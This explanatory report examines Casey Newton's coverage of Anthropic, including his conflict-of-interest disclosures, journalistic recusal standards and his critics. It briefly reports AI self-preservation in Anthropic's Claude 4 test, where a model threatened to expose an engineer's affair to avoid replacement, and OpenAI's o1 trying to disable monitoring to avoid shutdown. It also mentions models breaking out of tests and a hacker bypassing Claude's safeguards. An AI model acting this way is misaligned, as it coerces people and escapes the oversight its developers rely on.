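Grieco's remark came from a statement that accompanied Anthropic's announcement, and Cisco was a launch partner. The remark shows that a large company was willing to publicly endorse the project, but it isn't an independent check. The remaining source, Stamos, is a credible judge, but he works in an industry that benefits when customers worry about attacks. Newton quoted nobody who doubted Anthropic's claims, and nobody who maintains OpenBSD, FFmpeg or Linux. The maintainers might have been able to say whether the flaws were real and how bad they were.

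Stamos gave the column's best account of what was still unknown. If Mythos was only one step beyond human ability, the supply of flaws was huge but finite, and defenders could eventually fix them. If each new model discovered kinds of flaws that people had never imagined, defenders might never finish. Project Glasswing makes much more sense in the first case.

Anthropic also told Newton that it had briefed senior American officials before the launch and offered to help the government evaluate Mythos. This information was useful because the Pentagon was then in court trying to label the company a supply chain risk. But Newton had only Anthropic's account, and he wrote that it wasn't clear whether the government was accepting the offer.

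He wrote that there was "a case to be made" that Glasswing was Anthropic's founding argument in action. But he called the premise "deeply uncomfortable" because it means protecting people from dangerous models by building them first, under almost no regulation.

Glasswing also concentrated power. Newton quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now held "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits" for almost every well-known software project. Such exploits attack flaws that a program's developers haven't yet had a chance to fix. Newton added that thieves now had much more reason to steal the model.

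This coverage is more critical than anything a company would write about its own launch, but most of the criticism accepts that Mythos was as powerful as Anthropic said. If Anthropic had exaggerated, the achievement would be smaller and there would be less reason to worry about power and theft. Newton raised the possibility of hype, then largely dropped it after speaking to Stamos.

Ben Thompson's criticism in Stratechery that June came from his distrust of Anthropic's confidence in its own good intentions. It did not depend on any claim of hype, and Newton could not have settled it by asking security experts.

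### Claude Fable

Platformer returned to the question of hype in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added guardrails. It covered the release in a short, unsigned item near the end of *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, after a long interview with the researcher Molly Kinder. The item gave a doubter more space than the April column had. The AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that the model had gone from being too dangerous to release to being publicly available in two months, and said people had fallen for Anthropic's routine again. Platformer introduced him as a "vocal skeptic" who was "conspicuously silent" about what the model could do.

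The item also contained better evidence on Mythos than Newton had in April. The Firefox team had reported that its bug fixes rose from 76 in March to 423 in April. That makes it hard to dismiss Mythos as purely a marketing stunt, but it doesn't establish that the public would have been in danger if Anthropic had released the model.

Marcus's complaint about the two months depends on how well the guardrails work. Fable passes questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. If it does so reliably, Anthropic could withhold Mythos and release Fable without contradicting itself. Anthropic said at launch that it had made Fable "safe for general use", but Platformer treated this as unsettled. It reported Anthropic's statement that testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats all the guardrails. It also noted that a hacker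 had bypassed an earlier Claude model's safeguards that year and used it to steal Mexican government data. Platformer added that Fable cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 and that Anthropic would now keep paying customers' usage data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

Platformer relied on other people for an early opinion of the model itself. Mollick, who often tests models before the public can, said Fable beat almost every other public model by a considerable margin. Dan Shipper of the media company Every found it impressive but very slow and expensive. Their judgements matched that of Willison (2026), who had no special access. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, Willison described spending about five and a half hours with the model on 9 June, the day of its release, finding it slow and expensive, and struggling to find a task it couldn't do.

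Platformer ran its own test about two months later. In *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, Ella Markianos described using Fable to build an imitation of Newton. She gave it nearly six years of Platformer posts, every edit Newton had made to her articles and almost a year of the team's private chats. It wrote a "pretty good" column about the White House's voluntary framework for releasing AI models, and Newton accepted its first pitch. But it broke down halfway through one story and made about one factual error in every two columns. It was also a much worse editor than Newton. About 70% of its comments were off the mark, compared with roughly 5% of his.

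Those are one person's estimates, and Markianos did not give a rival model the same job. Even so, readers learn more about Claude's limits from the piece than from Newton's January columns. A website only has to please its owner, while Markianos could compare Claude's work with that of an editor she knew well.

### Interviews on Hard Fork

Newton's best-known interviews with Anthropic staff took place on Hard Fork rather than in Platformer. Dario Amodei was a guest in 2023 and again in February 2025. In May 2024, Anthropic researcher Josh Batson discussed interpretability, the effort to work out what is happening inside a neural network. Mike Krieger, then chief product officer, discussed Claude 4 in May 2025. In January 2026, Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character, discussed the model's new constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to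 have.

Nearly all of these guests appeared when Anthropic had something to present. Amodei's second appearance came just after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hard Fork's *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* lists the new model among its subjects, along with the AI arms race with China and Amodei's hopes and fears for the next two years. The arms race is a good subject for testing a safety-first lab because critics expect competition to weaken its promises. The show itself billed the conversation to potential listeners as "candid".

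The Krieger interview raised a more awkward subject, a test Anthropic ran before releasing Claude 4. Anthropic put the model in a fictional company and let it discover that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic published this result itself, so the hosts could raise it fairly easily, without a leak or special access. It is harder to ask a product chief why the company was comfortable selling the model anyway, and what result would have made it stop.

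Little of this seems to have become a Platformer column. In January 2026, Platformer's page of Anthropic coverage listed no column devoted to interpretability or the blackmail test, and Claude 4 had been a secondary item. Platformer's subheadings in the weeks after Askell's interview did not mention the constitution, though one secondary item concerned "Dario Amodei's Oppenheimer moment". The newsletter did sometimes reuse podcast material. In 2026, it published highlights from a live Hard Fork event, including a conversation with Dylan Field, the chief executive of the design company Figma.

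Platformer started its own podcast that year. Early guests included Kinder, Google's James Manyika and Clara Shih, who had left a big technology company to work on how AI affects careers. None of them worked at Anthropic. Newton's interviews with the people who build Claude generally appeared on Hard Fork, where new episodes were free.

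## Is disclosure enough? Newton's critics and defenders

Newton discloses his conflict of interest often and in a predictable place, and leaves readers to allow for it. A stricter view is that when a journalist's partner works for a company this central to the beat, someone else should write the coverage, or at least an outside editor should have the final say. Newton's published critics mostly complain instead that he accepted the AI industry's account of itself. He was already arguing along those lines before his partner worked at Anthropic.

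Published praise or criticism of the disclosure itself from named readers is hard to find. The arguments over disclosure and recusal therefore have to be judged on general principles, and journalists' own codes of ethics are the most useful standard.

### The case for telling readers

Kara Swisher, a prominent American technology journalist, set a well-known precedent for Newton's arrangement when she published a personal statement disclosing that her spouse was a Google executive. *Personal ethics statements by staff*, a guide for newsrooms, cites her statement as an example and treats such declarations as the most specific of three layers of ethical standards, below the profession's broad principles and an employer's code of conduct. At Platformer, Newton wrote both the employer's code and the personal declaration, so the company has no separate standard to hold him to.

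The argument for disclosure is that readers who know about Newton's fiancé know which way he might lean and can compare his columns with other reporting, while keeping a columnist who understands the industry. Disclosure may also improve the work, because it makes a soft column about Anthropic easier to criticize. Newton cited the relationship as one reason he consulted outside experts about Mythos.

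But readers learn from Newton's disclosure only the direction of a possible bias, not its size, and they can allow for that bias only in what he publishes. If he decides not to pursue a tip about Anthropic, readers see neither a column nor a disclosure.

The Society of Professional Journalists' *Code of Ethics* tells American journalists to avoid conflicts of interest, "real or perceived", and to disclose the unavoidable ones. Newton discloses his conflict, but whether he does enough to avoid it depends on what counts as unavoidable. He could hardly expect his partner to turn down a job for a newsletter, and he could not cover AI properly while ignoring one of its leading companies. He also puts the notice on columns about OpenAI and Meta, conceding that the conflict extends across the industry, so avoiding it completely would mean giving up much of his beat.

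Newton could, however, pass the columns mainly about Anthropic to Choo or Markianos, so his conflict of interest in those columns is partly a choice. The Society of Professional Journalists describes its code as a guide, "not a set of rules", which leaves the question to him.

### Recusal and outside editors

The New York Times leaves less to the individual journalist. An older edition of its staff handbook, *Ethical Journalism*, bars staff from writing about relatives or people close to them, including companions as well as spouses. The ban doesn't automatically extend to those people's employers. If a partner's activities might create a conflict, the journalist must discuss it with a supervising editor and with either the standards editor or the deputy editorial page editor. Sometimes telling them is enough. If the paper considers the problem serious, the journalist may have to withdraw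 from some coverage, change beats or even move from business news to the culture desk.

Times reporters disclose conflicts of interest to an editor who can reassign the story, while Newton discloses his to readers, who can cancel their subscriptions but can't give the column to someone else.

The Times handbook's example of a possible conflict is a business reporter whose brother or daughter has a high-profile job on Wall Street. A software engineer whose work lies outside Newton's focus on products and policy is a milder case in one way, but Newton lives with him, and Anthropic comes up constantly in AI coverage. A Times editor could reasonably have let Newton carry on or kept him away from columns mainly about Anthropic. Under Newton's own policy, only he makes that decision.

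Newton's policy falls short of the Times handbook more clearly on money. The Times can ask staff to affirm that, as far as they know, no spouse or companion has holdings that might raise doubts about the employee's impartiality. Newton has not said whether his fiancé owns Anthropic stock, and that silence would not satisfy an editor who asked. The Times also holds technology reporters to the same rules as business reporters, who face stricter limits than most of the newsroom.

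The New York Times also requires freelancers to follow the handbook on Times assignments, a rule that may have covered Newton as co-host of Hard Fork. The show kept interviewing Anthropic staff after his partner joined the company, so the paper evidently did not bar it from covering Anthropic, though it may have set conditions in private.

iMediaEthics' *New York Times' Editorial Page Editor recuses himself from 2020 election coverage* reported that James Bennet would not discuss, assign or edit the opinion desk's work on the presidential election because his brother was running. A large newspaper has other editors who can take over. If Newton recused himself from Anthropic coverage, the work would pass to colleagues who normally answer to him, and they would need a different editor.

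Platformer could hire an outside editor to read the Anthropic columns and, more usefully, to help decide which Anthropic stories the newsletter pursues. A part-time editor might not cost much, but people subscribe to Platformer largely for Newton's judgement, and an editor who could overrule him would change what they are paying for.

Recusal can also be unfair to the journalist. McCann (1990) asked in *When a journalist's spouse creates a conflict of interests* whether newsrooms should "penalize" a reporter for a partner's activities. A salaried reporter who changes beats usually keeps the salary, but Newton would give up a subject that helps his own business.

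*Avoiding Conflict of Interest*, RTDNA's guidance for broadcast journalists, tells them to conduct their private lives with no real or apparent conflicts. Few people with working partners could be sure of meeting that standard.

NPR has a more workable rule. *Journalistic Ethics and Full Disclosure* (2015) quotes the rule, under which NPR journalists tell their supervisors and the public about divided loyalties, including those arising from a spouse's interests, and recuse themselves "when necessary". Newton already tells the public. If NPR applies a similar rule to Machine Gods, he will have a supervisor to tell about conflicts involving the podcast, but still none for the newsletter.

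### "The phony comforts of AI skepticism"

Newton's critics make a complaint that neither an outside editor nor a longer disclosure notice would answer. Much of their argument concerns Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which he published on 5 December 2024. He had just attended the Curve, a conference in Berkeley for people from AI companies, safety research, universities and government, and came away thinking that critics of AI fell into two camps. One, which he associated with outsiders, held that AI "is fake and sucks". Newton sided with the other, which he associated with people who build or study the technology, and which held that AI was real and dangerous.

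To show that AI was real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the following year. He put more weight on a list of uses, which included detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice and restoring an ALS patient's lost voice.

To show that AI was dangerous, Newton quoted Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who said the company was seeing 750 million attempted attacks a day, up from about 100 million some months earlier. He also described OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When the model believed that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down for acting on its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. Newton acknowledged that OpenAI had given the model every chance to misbehave.

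Newton's main example of a sceptic was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. Marcus had collected questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered absurdly, but GPT-4 got them right. Newton concluded that sceptics were "staring at the floor" of what AI could do while its developers raised the ceiling. Marcus told him that newer models had learned the published examples and still failed on slight variations. He also objected to assuming that past growth would continue, noting that babies double in size every month or two "until they don't".

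Newton's partner started at Anthropic the month after the essay, so the job cannot explain it. Even if his partner was already applying by then, that would not explain why Newton had supported a pause in AI development on similar grounds in March 2023.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus agreed with more of Newton's essay than his tone might suggest. He too wanted AI regulation, and thought that even a 5% chance of being wrong about the limits of language models was reason to prepare immediately. He objected to the two camps because an AI system can be both unreliable and dangerous, for instance if an army chooses targets using a model that makes things up. He also said Newton had linked him with a view he did not hold, that superintelligence might never arrive and language models would fade as NFTs had. Marcus had told Newton by email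 that human-level AI would come, though it would need new ideas.

Marcus has the stronger case in that exchange, because Newton's essay contradicts itself. Further down, Newton reports that Marcus expects powerful AI to arrive eventually by other means. The rise in cyberattacks also doesn't rebut someone who already thinks language models are dangerous. But events have supported Newton's view of how much the models would improve. Anthropic announced Mythos only sixteen months later.

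Newton answered his critics in a follow-up for paying subscribers. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus complained that the follow-up accused sceptics of intellectual dishonesty. He challenged Newton to invite him and other critics onto Hard Fork, and also quoted people who were not generally critical of Newton. David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, called Newton's reporting "generally excellent" but thought he was missing the point. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf argued that AI was real and the hype around it was manufactured, a position that fits neither of Newton's camps.

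The educator Benjamin Riley counted at least nine kinds of sceptic. In *11th December 2024*, Willison (2024) accepted a place among those who try to understand what the technology can and can't do. His first impressions of Claude Fable 5 suggest that sceptics of this kind readily recognised progress.

### Sympathy and access

Paris Marx, a critic of the technology industry, used the essay to criticize technology journalism in general. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, Marx argued that Newton's list of uses was overwhelmingly positive and that many of the linked stories did not support the conclusions Newton drew from them. Marx also called superintelligence a myth, and thought that belief in it leads to regulation that suits the industry and that Sam Altman had promoted the idea for this reason when governments began to discuss rules.

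Marx saw a broader habit among reporters, who in the 2010s had adopted terms such as "sharing economy" from companies like Uber, making it harder to see what the companies were doing to workers. Newton had also tried to keep an open mind about cryptocurrency, and later said he deeply regretted it. Marx praised Newton's investigation of working conditions for Facebook's content moderators, but regarded such good work as an exception in the field.

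Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, was harsher. In *The phony comforts of AI optimism*, he argued that generative AI had failed to deliver meaningful advances and that Newton and Roose promoted it without facing its economic and ethical problems. The jump in Firefox's bug fixes suggests that his claim about the technology no longer holds. Zitron separately accused Newton, in a passage that Marcus quotes, of repeating Mark Zuckerberg's claims about the metaverse "as a means of retaining access".

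That charge is hard to prove, but the incentive it describes existed before the relationship with Anthropic became personal. Platformer ran its first exclusive on Anthropic's usage data in the same month as the essay. Access is still part of what Newton offers an audience. In September 2026, NPR promoted Machine Gods partly on access to "the leaders actively shaping the future of technology".

Access was also part of what first attracted Long (2025) to Hard Fork. In *Why I stopped listening to Hard Fork*, Long had learned a lot from the show's interviews with people such as Amodei, but by October 2025 thought it increasingly resembled corporate marketing. The hosts had played voice messages from critics that July, but Long saw this as a way to deflect the criticism, since most of the points never came up again. Long did not mention Newton's partner, and thought Newton and Roose were equally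 "too close to, or even too invested in" their subject.

Other readers were more sympathetic to Newton's view of AI. Birchtree's *AI, self-driving, and evolving your opinions on new tech over time* approvingly quoted his argument about everyday uses and lamented that online debate sorts people into boosters and detractors. Newton's two camps are a fair example of this sorting.

By October 2026 Newton had changed how he divided the AI debate. He and Roose called their approach "AI realism", according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR*. They put sceptics such as Marcus and Emily Bender at one extreme, and at the other "accelerationists" who want the government to spread the technology as fast as possible. They accused both groups of self-interest. They promised to take lab employees' warnings of catastrophe seriously, but said they had always resisted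 being "doomer journalists".

This describes Marcus more fairly than the essay did. It also puts Anthropic's stated position, that AI is powerful and dangerous and needs some rules, fairly close to the hosts' own. That view may be right, but a columnist who holds it will tend to find Anthropic's reasoning sensible regardless of whom he is engaged to, and another editor who shared his outlook would probably not notice this tendency.

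### Columns before and after January 2025

The table compares a selection of Newton's free columns on AI safety and policy from before and after his partner's job began. This is a rough check on whether the job changed the coverage.

| Date | Column | Tie disclosed? | Main criticism of Anthropic | Outside voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *The AI industry really should slow down a little* | No tie yet | None specific; Anthropic appears once, as a chatbot maker | Emily Bender; the open letter |
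| June 2024 | *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* | No tie yet | None; mainly about OpenAI | The letter's signatories |
| 5 December 2024 | *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* | No tie yet | None; Anthropic appears in passing | Gary Marcus, Scott Alexander, CJ Moses |
| March 2025 | *America crafts an AI action plan* | Yes | Dressed up safety as national security and played on fear of DeepSeek | AI companies' policy proposals |
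| February 2026 | *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* | Yes | Dropped its pledge to pause; pursued military contracts | Alan Rozenshtein |
| 7 April 2026 | *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* | Yes | Builds dangerous models in order to protect people from them | Alex Stamos, Anthony Grieco, Kelsey Piper |
| 10 September 2026 | *The AI safety vibe shift* | Yes | A former researcher's charge of irresponsibility; models that broke out of tests | Jacob Coxon, Bernie Sanders, Josh Hawley |

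Newton continued to publish criticism of Anthropic after January 2025, and all the specific criticism in the table dates from after his partner took the job. This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because his earlier columns barely mention the company and so give no baseline. Anthropic was also far more powerful in 2026 than in 2023, which gave any columnist more to criticise, so Newton could have become softer on the company and still have published everything in the table.

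Some of the later criticism also comes from people Newton quotes. In September he quoted Coxon's charge that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly", but did not endorse it in his own words. He also quoted Senator Hawley's word "reckless", which referred to OpenAI. He mentioned that Anthropic had hired METR, a research organisation, to investigate its models' break-ins.

The comparison also depends on which columns are included. Adding Newton's enthusiastic pieces about Claude Code from January 2026 would make the later half look friendlier. Adding the subscriber-only editions, such as the one in which Newton and Markianos covered Trump's warmer words for Anthropic that April, could shift the result in either direction.

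Even a complete archive would leave out the stories Newton chose not to write and the questions he never asked the company. Readers can see, for example, that he gave the abandoned safety pledge only three paragraphs, but not whether he considered writing a full column about it.
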